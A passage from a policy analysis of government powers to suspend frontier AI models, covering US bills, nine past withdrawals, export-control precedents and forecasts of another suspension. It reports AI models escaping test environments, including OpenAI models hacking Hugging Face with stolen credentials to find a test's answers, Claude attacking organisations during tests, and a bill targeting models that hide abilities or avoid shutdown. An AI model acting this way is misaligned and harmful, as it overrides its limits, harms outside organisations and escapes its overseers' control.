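The bill contains part of an incremental-risk test. When the danger is that a model helps someone build a weapon, only help that is "not publicly available" counts. A developer could argue that help is publicly available if a rival's public model also provides it. But the bill separately excludes information that people can find in similar form outside foundation models, the broad class that includes Claude and GPT. The Secretary could take that wording to mean that comparisons with other AI models don't count. Anthropic's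 main defence in June was such a comparison, so courts would probably have to decide whether the bill allows it.

The act might not prevent a repeat of the June letter either. It would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but an official who gave a different reason, such as diversion to foreign military intelligence, could apparently still use export law. Lutnick's letter already cited the military-intelligence rule.

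### A lower bar and a higher one

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably produce more suspensions than the FRONTIER Act. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran announced the bill in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that an AI's attempts to hide its abilities or avoid a shutdown could also trigger an order. Developers would have to build ways to slow a model down as well as switch it off, and fines could reach $20 million a day. Slowing a model down would inconvenience customers less than an outage, but officials might also be more willing to order it.

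Anthropic's draft bill would make suspensions much harder. The company had been circulating it privately in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the danger justifying a suspension would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

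Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the draft favours developers in court. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risks. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

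Hashim said Anthropic's draft arguably made a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. That depends on whether the June letter was lawful. If it was, the draft would take a fast, flexible power away from the government. If it wasn't, the draft would give officials a clear power they now lack, though one that is slow and hard to use. Under the draft, the department would have had to show a judge evidence of an imminent disaster before Anthropic's customers lost access in June. The department has published nothing close to that, but officials might also struggle to assemble such evidence quickly when a model really was dangerous.

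As the only company to have been subject to a suspension, Anthropic has an obvious interest in making suspensions hard. Yet in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, it said the government should have legal authority to block dangerous models. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded to criticism of the company's draft bill by saying that it put existing proposals into legislative language and left out some things the company wanted, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thought that even an incomplete draft could become the starting point for a compromise. Cimino promised to revise the wording that would override state laws, but a narrower override would not by itself make it easier for the Commerce Department to win in court.

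None of these proposals is close to becoming law. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing their own proposal to let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, thought guardrails for frontier models made sense, but Trump saw no role for Congress, according to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

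## How often governments have withdrawn AI systems, and on what grounds

Governments outside the United States had been cutting off AI services for more than three years before the June order, and the cutoffs usually lasted a few weeks or months. The table lists nine withdrawals between February 2023 and early December 2026. Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante Privacy, ordered four of them.

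| System | Government | Date | Main ground | Legal instrument | Days unavailable | Condition of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Italy | 2 February 2023 | Child safety, privacy | Urgent order under EU privacy law | At least 162 | Age checks, new privacy notice, tools for reporting content |
| ChatGPT | Italy | 30 March 2023 | Privacy | Urgent order under EU privacy law | 29 | New privacy notice, age gate, right to object to training |
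| DeepSeek | Italy | 30 January 2025 | Privacy | Definitive order under EU privacy law | Over 400, still blocked in March 2026 | None set |
| DeepSeek (new downloads only) | South Korea | 15 February 2025 | Privacy | Recommendation that the company accepted | 72 | Company carries out the regulator's recommendations |
| Clothoff | Italy | 1 October 2025 | Sexual images, child safety | Urgent order under EU privacy law | Unknown | Unknown |
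| Grok | Indonesia | 10 January 2026 | Sexual images | Ministry's blocking order | 22 | Written commitments from X |
| Grok | Malaysia | 11 January 2026 | Sexual images | Regulator's blocking order | 12 | Working safeguards |
| Grok | Philippines | Mid-January 2026 | Sexual images | Government blocking order | About 7 | Removal of the image-editing tool |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | United States | 12 June 2026 | National security, cyber misuse | Export-control letter | 18 | New safeguard and commitments |

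The day counts start with the order and end when the service returned or the order was lifted. Seven of the nine withdrawals ended after the company changed its product or promised to.

The table leaves out bans that apply only to government devices, such as the many bans on DeepSeek. In these cases, a government is choosing its own tools, as any employer might, and the public can still use the app. The table also leaves out the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude for the same reason.

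Orders that affect only a model's training are also missing. In August 2024, for example, Ireland's data protection regulator went to court to stop the social network X from training the chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts. X agreed to stop, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), but Grok stayed available.

### How a privacy order switches off a chatbot

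Replika, a chatbot made by the American company Luka, plays a virtual friend, romantic partner or mentor. In early 2023, press reports described tests in which it gave children wholly unsuitable replies. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, found that Luka required only a name, an email address and a gender to sign up, and did not block users who said they were underage. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) therefore barred Luka from processing the personal data of users in Italy.

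The order relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets a regulator limit or ban a company's use of personal data. Since a chatbot practically has to process what users type to hold a conversation, Luka blocked all access from Italy. In June 2026, an order about foreigners similarly led Anthropic to block access for everyone.

Luka asked twice that spring for the order to be lifted. On 22 June the Garante agreed to suspend the order if the company met six conditions, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). Luka had to check ages at registration, for instance, and stop children from immediately trying again with a different date of birth. It had also offered to end sexual conversations for users in Italy. On 14 July Luka was still describing what it would do once the service reopened, so by then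 Replika had been unavailable for at least 162 days.

After Luka complied, the Garante fined it €5 million for its practices at the time of the first order and opened a new inquiry into how the company trained its model (Garante Privacy's *AI*). Luka challenged the fine in court.

### ChatGPT in Italy

The Garante's second case began with a data breach at ChatGPT on 20 March 2023. Ten days later, the Garante's president issued an urgent order against OpenAI without waiting for the other members, who ratified it on 8 April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

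Most of the regulator's objections had little to do with the breach. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) lists the lack of a proper privacy notice or a legal basis for training on personal data, and false statements about real people. These problems had existed since OpenAI launched ChatGPT four months earlier, but the breach drew the regulator's attention to them.

OpenAI blocked access from Italy and offered to cooperate, IRIS, a European legal journal, reported. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would "of course defer" to the Italian government (The Decoder (2023)). On 11 April the Garante set its terms, which Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* describes:

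- By 30 April, OpenAI had to explain how ChatGPT used people's data and ask users in Italy to confirm that they were adults. People also had to be able to object to training on their data, and to get false information about them corrected or deleted.
- By 15 May, it had to run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet.
- By 31 May, it had to submit a plan for a stronger age-verification system, to be working by 30 September.

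ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported that OpenAI had by then published more information about its use of data and given European users a form for keeping their chats out of training. The Garante restored access partly on the basis of promises, since the age-verification system and the information campaign were still to come, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

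In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to run the required campaign. A Rome court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, ruling that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland's regulator once that regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). PPC Land reported that the court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken privacy law, and the 2023 ban was not part of the case. As with the June order, the company got its service back by negotiating, and no court decided whether the government had been right to interrupt it.

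### Grok in South-East Asia

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into X. Around the start of January 2026, many X users were asking Grok to undress real people in photographs, and it was posting the results publicly. Some of the pictures showed children. On 9 January, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers.

Indonesia blocked Grok the next day. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called sexual deepfakes made without consent a serious violation of human rights. Malaysia followed on 11 January. Its communications regulator had sent notices to X and xAI earlier that month, and said their replies relied mainly on users to report abuse. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The Philippines still went ahead with its own block soon afterwards.

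The Philippines restored access to Grok after about a week, when xAI promised to remove the image-editing tool there. Malaysia restored it on 23 January, once its regulator was satisfied with the new safeguards. Indonesia followed on 1 February, after X sent a letter describing its measures. Indonesian officials said they would block Grok again if they found further violations. Five months later, US Commerce Secretary Lutnick reserved a similar right over Anthropic's models.

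These governments had an easier problem than the Garante had with ChatGPT. They objected to one function, which xAI could restrict without rebuilding the rest of the chatbot, and anyone could check whether that function still worked. Local internet providers could also impose the blocks without xAI's help. However, users can get round such blocks with a virtual private network, which makes their connection appear to come from another country.

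Most other governments saw the same pictures and left Grok online. Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations. Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, has the longest record of blocking chatbots, but it did not block Grok. It had formally warned users of deepfake services in December (Garante Privacy's *Delibera 18 dicembre 2025* (2026)). CoinGeek reported in January that the warning named Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff, and that the Garante was working with its Irish counterpart.

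### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

Two countries acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek within about two weeks of each other in early 2025, with very different results. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January. The company replied that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian stores, and was not subject to the GDPR. The Garante found that people in Italy could still use the website, and on 30 January it banned the company from processing their data.

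Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) banned DeepSeek on the grounds that it had not answered the main questions, offered its privacy notice only in English, stored data in China and had no representative in the EU. The ban was "definitive" and set no conditions for DeepSeek's return, whereas the earlier bans on Replika and ChatGPT were temporary.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission recommended that DeepSeek suspend its service while it fixed its privacy practices. According to Fortune (2025), the company accepted and admitted that it had given too little thought to Korean privacy law. The app was removed from Korean app stores on the evening of 15 February. Existing users could keep using it, but officials advised them not to enter personal information (Asia Business Daily, *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*).

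The regulator found that DeepSeek had transferred users' data and prompts without permission (Reuters' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025)), and officials said some information had gone to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In March DeepSeek let users keep their data out of training, according to Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*. The regulator let DeepSeek decide when to return, provided it carried out the recommendations, Asia Business Daily reported. Downloads resumed on 28 April with a Korean-language privacy policy (Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*).

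DeepSeek's app was back in South Korea after 72 days but still blocked in Italy more than 400 days after the order. Korean officials asked for less, but it probably mattered as much that DeepSeek negotiated with them, whereas in Italy it denied that the law applied to it. In the other withdrawals too, every company known to have negotiated got its service back, or at least got the order lifted.

### The grounds that have recurred

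Five of the nine withdrawals were over sexual images or child safety, and they involved Replika, Clothoff and Grok. Three were mainly over privacy and involved ChatGPT and DeepSeek. One, the June order, was over national security and cyber misuse.

A regulator's legal grounds for blocking an AI system may not reveal its main concern. Clothoff makes fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs, and the Garante was plainly most worried about the harm to the people in them. Liguori and Ciapparelli (2025), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff*, explain that the Garante still had to identify breaches of privacy law. It found that the company, based in the British Virgin Islands, did not effectively stop people from uploading photographs of children, and that the word "Fake" stamped on the pictures was barely visible. Privacy law applies to almost any AI service that handles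 information about people, so a regulator can use it against many kinds of harm.

Governments have had other occasions to withdraw a model on security grounds. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in the summer, and Claude attacked three other organisations during Anthropic's tests. These were real intrusions, but no government publicly withdrew a model in response.

Security cases are also harder to resolve publicly. Anyone could see what Grok was posting, or read DeepSeek's privacy notice, and check later whether the company had fixed the problem. A government that withdraws a model over a jailbreak must decide how much remaining risk it will accept, and if it keeps its evidence secret, as in June, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is consistent.

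### Whether one withdrawal led to the next

Italy is the best test of whether a government that withdraws one AI system goes on to withdraw others. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued its ChatGPT order 56 days after its Replika order, using the same article of the GDPR and the same emergency procedure. The Replika case had shown that a foreign developer would obey within days. The first order probably made the second easier, at least to draft.

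The Garante then went 22 months without blocking any AI service in the table, although developers released many new chatbots in that time. Its third and fourth orders, both in 2025, had separate triggers. Any pattern the first order started was irregular.

Selection may also explain repeat orders, because the regulator most willing to block chatbots will tend to be the first to block one and the first to do it twice, even if the first order has no effect on the second. In 2023, regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations into ChatGPT under the same law. None of them blocked it, and by March 2026 none had published a final decision about its launch, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. The Garante was unusual from the start, so its four orders may reflect its own willingness to act more than any effect of the Replika case.

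The Garante may now find it harder to block the largest developers. All four companies it blocked lacked a recognised base in the EU at the time. Luka said it had one in the Netherlands but gave no proof. Under the GDPR, a company with an EU base answers mainly to the regulator in that country, which is Ireland for OpenAI. Other regulators can still take emergency measures on their own territory for up to three months. The Rome judgment makes it risky for the Garante to act alone against such a company for longer than that.

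None of the other five governments in the table has publicly withdrawn a second AI system. But less than six months have passed since the first withdrawal in the United States, and less than a year since those in the three South-East Asian countries, so it is too early to say that these four governments won't withdraw another.

The evidence that governments copy one another is also thin. No other country blocked ChatGPT after Italy did. A South Korean official mentioned Italy's ban on DeepSeek when announcing South Korea's own pause, but South Korea chose a gentler method and relied on its own findings. The response to Grok looks more like imitation, since three neighbouring countries acted within about a week, but a shared trigger explains most of it. All three were reacting to the same flood of pictures, and Malaysia had begun pressing X before Indonesia's block. Indonesia may still have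 made it easier for the others by going first.

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

A withdrawal by the European Commission would be larger than any of the earlier ones outside the United States. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in all 27 EU countries. The Act sets out a series of steps, not all of which are compulsory:

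1. The Commission asks the developer for documents and information.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can demand access to the model for this purpose, including the source code.
3. It can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.
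4. Under Article 93, it can request that the developer comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".
5. It can fine a developer that refuses.

Under the Act, withdrawing a product means stopping its further supply, while a recall also disables it for customers who already have it. For a model that runs on its developer's servers, a withdrawal might shut out only new customers, much as South Korea's pause of DeepSeek did, but a recall would cut off everyone in the EU.

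Article 93 requires a "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk. A request to withdraw or recall a model need only be "necessary and appropriate", and the dialogue with the developer is optional. These rules would let the Commission act quickly, but it would have to give reasons that could withstand a challenge in the EU's courts. In the meantime, a developer willing to pay a fine could keep the model online, which Anthropic could not lawfully do in June.

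The first test of these powers may come soon. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's intrusions (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The investigations could open in December or slip to January. So far the Commission has only sent both companies questions, in October, partly to learn whether their models had hit any organisation based in the EU. A spokesperson said it was still assessing the replies.

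The Act may not apply. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers contested its reach as soon as the inquiry became public. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the same doubt about models that escape from a test environment. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies were running tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. The exemption also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission might argue that a test met that description once the model reached the internet and attacked real organisations, though neither company had meant to test it there.

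Even if the Act applies, withdrawal would be an odd remedy, because the fault lay in how the companies contained their models during tests. Taking a public chatbot away from European customers would not make those tests safer. A fine of up to 3% of yearly sales, or binding promises about future testing, would address the problem more directly. The investigations could still lead to a withdrawal if they found a danger in a model already in public use.

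### Missing cases

Nine cases are too few to estimate a rate with confidence, and the total depends on how they are grouped. The three Grok blocks were reactions to one event. Counting them as one episode and DeepSeek's two cases as another leaves six episodes in nearly four years.

The table also over-represents governments that publish their decisions. The Garante puts its orders online in full, often with an English translation, which makes its cases easy to find. Other regulators may have had AI services removed by privately asking the developer or an app store.

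China is probably the largest gap in the table. In June 2025, its internet regulator announced that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and automated agents, in the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse. If even 1% of those cases were removals, China withdrew more AI products in a few months than all the governments in the table did in almost four years. But the regulator gave only a total, not the date, grounds or length of each removal. Many of the products were probably small tools whose removal would matter little outside the companies that made them.

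The cases also provide little evidence about frontier models themselves. Outside the United States, governments acted against consumer services, in one country at a time, mostly over what those services did with personal data or images. They seldom targeted businesses that had built software on the underlying models. Italy's order, for instance, applied to ChatGPT, and Microsoft continued to offer OpenAI's technology in its search engine there. Only the June order named particular models and cut them off from customers around the world.

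## How likely another suspension is

The Commerce Department sent "is informed" letters about chips and chip-design software for almost four years before it sent one about an AI model. The aftermath of those earlier letters gives some idea of what might follow the June order. Officials have also had several occasions since July to suspend another frontier model, and they have not publicly done so. On this evidence, another US suspension in the next year is a serious possibility but less likely than not.

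### Earlier letters to technology companies

Recipients rarely publicise these letters. Three sets became public largely because listed companies have to tell investors about events that could seriously hurt their sales.

| Letters | What needed a licence | Time in force | What ended them | Later letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD, August 2022 | Their most powerful AI chips, for China and Russia | 42 days | BIS replaced them with a general rule | Several |
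| Nvidia, April 2025 | The H20, a weaker chip designed for China | 96 days until officials promised licences | Talks between Nvidia and the government | None known on the H20 |
| Cadence, Siemens and Synopsys, May 2025 | Chip-design software, for China | About 40 days | A trade agreement with China | None known |

In a 2022 letter, officials told Nvidia that its A100 and H100 chips might be put to military use in China or Russia, much the same risk that Lutnick later cited to Anthropic. Within a week they had relaxed their order enough for Nvidia to keep developing the H100. Six weeks after the letter, BIS published a rule for every company selling comparable chips.

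Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that the rule allowed, and the government restricted those in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which the government also restricted. Officials had also told the company in mid-2023 that it needed licences for some sales to the Middle East. Nvidia faced at least three new licence requirements in the 32 months after the first letter.

The H20 letter cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in unsold stock and related charges. In July 2025 the company said officials had assured it that they would grant licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

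BIS sent the letters on design software during a trade dispute and withdrew them on 2 July 2025, after China agreed to ease its restrictions on rare earth exports. That October Trump threatened controls on "any and all critical software", but dropped the threat a few weeks later, after a truce with China.

The difference probably lies in what the government wanted. It consistently wanted to keep advanced computing away from China, so the question came up again with each new Nvidia chip. The software letters were useful mainly for bargaining, and officials had little reason to repeat them once they had a deal. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* treats the motive for the June order as similarly important. The order is ordinary politics if bad blood with Anthropic explains it, but if the reason was cybersecurity, the government's treatment of AI in that field deserves closer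 attention.

Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the restrictions were a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). In 2022, a general rule on chips followed the letters after six weeks, but 25 weeks after the June order BIS had published no such rule for models. It did issue a rule on remote access on 15 November, but that rule concerns advanced chips and servers (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*). It aims to stop restricted users from renting computing power in third countries.

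The chip letters were also less disruptive to repeat, because they blocked sales to only a few countries, whereas the June order took two models away from everyone. Officials may also doubt that the chip controls worked. Lawfare called them "a cautionary tale, not a template", because China's AI developers narrowed the gap with American ones during three years of tightening restrictions.

Encryption is an older example of a software control. Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies such as Netscape sold foreigners a version with short, weak keys. Officials relaxed the controls in stages and allowed most exports in January 2000, by which time foreign companies were selling strong encryption. A standing rule already covered new products, so the government did not need a series of sudden suspensions. If BIS wrote a rule for AI models, letters might become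 rare even as it restricted more models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best test of the government's intentions came on 21 July, five weeks after the June order, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*). The company concluded that the models, which got into five customer datasets, were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

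Amazon's report in June was about what an attacker might do with Fable 5. In July, OpenAI's models attacked a real company without anyone telling them to. If officials were suspending any model that showed dangerous cyber abilities, they had a much stronger case against OpenAI than against Anthropic.

Yet no federal order became public. Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing and monitored the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). On 29 July Trump said "We're looking at controls", but added that he didn't want to restrict the companies and come second to China. In September he opposed restrictions more firmly, writing "I'm not going to stifle Growth" in a post quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*. But he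 also said that the Justice Department would rein companies in if necessary.

Treasury Secretary Bessent, who had pressed Amodei to withdraw Fable 5 in June, told Congress after the Hugging Face attack that the best way to guarantee safety was to make developers liable for what they build. Victims might find that liability hard to enforce. Johnson (2026) found in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing law may offer no clear-cut way to hold a company responsible when its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, hack someone on their own.

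Congress and the White House mostly sought more information. Axios reported that Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI, and that the administration's secret framework for reviewing models had no process for companies to report such incidents publicly. A federal task force discussed national reporting standards on 12 November, almost four months after OpenAI's disclosure.

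An export-control letter would have been a poor tool in this case because it limits which foreigners can receive a technology, and OpenAI's models had caused the damage during the company's own tests. A letter could still have barred OpenAI's foreign engineers from working on the models, but that might have slowed the repair. The lack of an order is therefore only moderate evidence that officials have become reluctant to suspend models, and stronger evidence that they don't apply a capability test to every developer.

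### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had misled the public about its safety practices and developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

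Bonta relied on two state laws. One prohibits unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the other lets the state act against a "public nuisance", meaning something that interferes with rights the public shares. Bonta asked the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, and to fine each of the two OpenAI entities $2,500 per violation. If the court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations, the fines would come to only $400,000. They could be far larger if the court counted a violation for every user OpenAI had misled.

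OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It can make that argument to a judge before it has to change anything, whereas Anthropic had to obey Lutnick's letter at once. OpenAI's customers keep their access while the case continues. If the court finds a public nuisance, it might later stop OpenAI from running some models or tests, but probably not within hours.

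Other states could follow. Fifteen had already joined a coalition demanding information from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's office). If the federal government stays reluctant to act, state lawsuits may become the more common response to AI incidents.

### Other occasions since July

OpenAI and other companies went on to disclose more escapes from test environments, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*. Late disclosure makes an emergency suspension less likely because an attack is usually over by the time officials hear of it.

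The autumn releases gave officials another reason to act. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its "critical" rating for cybersecurity, and no public federal order followed. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, after Claude had attacked three organisations during its tests. If officials had mainly wanted an excuse to punish Anthropic, those attacks would have been a better one than the Amazon report.

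Officials have therefore passed up at least five occasions for a formal order since June: the GPT-5.6 preview, the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's test incidents, Astra and Anthropic's November release. If the chance of an order were 20% each time, officials would still pass up all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Even with a 45% chance, they would do so about one time in 20. It is therefore unlikely that officials would issue an order on most such occasions, but five occasions are too few to distinguish a government reluctant to issue orders from one that would issue them about a fifth of the time.

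Officials also continue to mention the possibility of another suspension. In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo against Anthropic, argued that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, 2026). The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the government's "voluntary" reviews as backed by the threat of immediate controls. If developers comply because of that threat, the absence of orders is partly a sign that the threat works.

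Outsiders can't easily tell how serious a problem would have to be to prompt an order. On 3 August, five senators asked the administration how it would distinguish isolated jailbreaks and repairable flaws from unacceptable risks, and how it would treat developers with comparable models consistently (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). The administration has published no such criteria, so forecasters have to rely mainly on its past behaviour.

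### A base rate

The simplest forecast assumes that suspensions arrive at random at a constant average rate. The chance of at least one in a future period is then

1 − exp(−rate × time)

where the rate is the number of past suspensions divided by the length of the period in which they happened. The US government has issued one order in the 47 months since January 2023, soon after ChatGPT made general-purpose AI models widely popular. That is a rate of 1/47 per month. Over the next 12 months, rate × time is about 0.255, and the formula gives about 22%.

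The answer changes greatly with the starting date:

| Start of the count | Months to early December 2026 | US orders | Chance of another within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023, early growth of ChatGPT | 47 | 1 | 22% |
| January 2025, Trump's return to office | 22.5 | 1 | 41% |
| April 2026, announcement of Mythos | 8 | 1 | 78% |

All three calculations use the same single order and differ only in how many months without one they include. Choosing a starting date therefore means deciding which past months most resemble the next 12.

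It is reasonable to start the count in April 2026 because officials had no model with such strong cyber abilities to worry about before Mythos, so their inaction in 2023 is little evidence of what they would do now. But April also looks like a natural start because the order came soon afterwards. If officials had left Mythos alone and suspended another model in 2028, people would probably start the count with that model instead.

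Starting a count shortly before an event makes the event look more frequent than it is. On the day of the June order, a count from April would have included one suspension in just over two months, which implies a more than 99% chance of another within a year. The same method now gives 78%, only because almost six months have passed without another order. If none comes by next June, it will give about 58%.

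One event is also not enough to estimate the rate precisely, whatever the starting date. For the count from January 2023, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 76%. The formula assumes that one order doesn't affect the chance of the next, but that is the main point in dispute.

January 2025 is probably the best compromise, because the same administration will be in office for the next 12 months and the date doesn't depend on when Mythos appeared. Its 41% should come down somewhat, since officials have passed up five occasions and Trump opposes restrictions, but not very far, because BIS keeps the power and more developers are reaching the level of Mythos. About 30% seems a fair estimate for a public US order in the next 12 months that takes a released frontier model away from some or all of its users. An estimate of 15% is defensible if the quarrel with Anthropic decided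 the matter, as is 50% if the new cyber abilities deserve more weight.

The chance of any government withdrawing any AI service is much higher. Six episodes worldwide since early 2023 imply a chance of about 78% over the next 12 months, though most of those episodes involved consumer chatbots in a single country.

### What forecasters expected

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be used to estimate the event's probability. Several markets opened after the June order, and their rules differ in important ways.

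On Manifold, people bet with play money. *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives* resolves to yes if the US government issues a new binding restriction by the end of 2026 on any American company's model other than Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A ban covering a single country counts, as does an order that officials later withdraw, but threats and draft rules don't. *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* covers legal requirements from any government on security or safety grounds, even for unreleased models. It excludes requests that a company could lawfully refuse, which would rule out the request over GPT-5.6.

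People bet real money on Polymarket. The tracking site Orrery followed one of its questions in *US Government removes public access to another major AI model in 2026?* (2026). To resolve yes, the question requires a formal act that takes a flagship model away from the American public, even briefly. An order aimed at foreigners counts if the developer responds by cutting off everyone, as Anthropic did. Orrery's *US government bans an open source AI model in 2026?* (2026) follows a question about a formal ban on public use of a downloadable model.

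| Question | Price | Size | Chance for 5–31 December at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another American model restricted (Manifold) | 52% on 17 June | 23 traders | 9% |
| OpenAI or xAI model restricted by law (Manifold) | 40% on 17 June | 5 traders | 7% |
| Another major model removed from the US public (Orrery) | 44% on 4 July | $5,500 traded | 8% |
| Open-source model banned in the US (Orrery) | 17% on 15 July | $262 traded | 3% |

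No event made public by 5 December clearly meets any of these four sets of rules. The last column shows calculated figures, not current prices. Each figure assumes that the constant rate implied by the summer price holds for the rest of the year. A trader who also lowered that rate after five months without a clearly qualifying event would arrive at a lower figure.

Early traders put the chance of another suspension between 17 June and the end of the year at 52%, equivalent to about 74% over 12 months. That is close to the 78% from a count that starts with Mythos. The traders were betting five days after a dramatic order and may have overestimated the rate, as someone would by starting a count just before the event. One account, marked as a bot, argued that the chance was near 70% because the government had just shown that it was willing to act and needed to do so only once more.

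That account's bet of 146 units of play money moved the price from 50% to about 57%. A price that one small bet can move that far does not reflect the considered view of many people. The Polymarket questions were little better. For comparison, 918 traders put $547,000 into a 2025 question about a US ban on DeepSeek, according to Struct's *DeepSeek banned in US before April*.

The Polymarket prices are also hard to reconcile with each other. In early July traders gave a 31% chance that the government would remove another Anthropic model from public access (Orrery's *US Government removes public access to another Anthropic AI model in 2026?*) and a 22% chance that it would remove a major Chinese one (Orrery's *US Government removes public access to a major Chinese AI model*). If the two events were independent, the chance of at least one would be 46%. Yet traders gave only a 44% chance that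 the government would remove any major model, a question that also covered OpenAI's and Google's models. The prices could be consistent if the government was likely to remove Anthropic's and Chinese models together, but a simpler explanation is that nobody had corrected them, since traders had put only about $25 into the question on Chinese models.

Small differences in a forecasting question's rules can also reverse its answer. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) covered controls on frontier AI up to 31 July 2026, which includes the June order, but it counted only controls that apply broadly, so an order to one company would not qualify. A forecaster could have given that question a very low probability while expecting the order against Anthropic.

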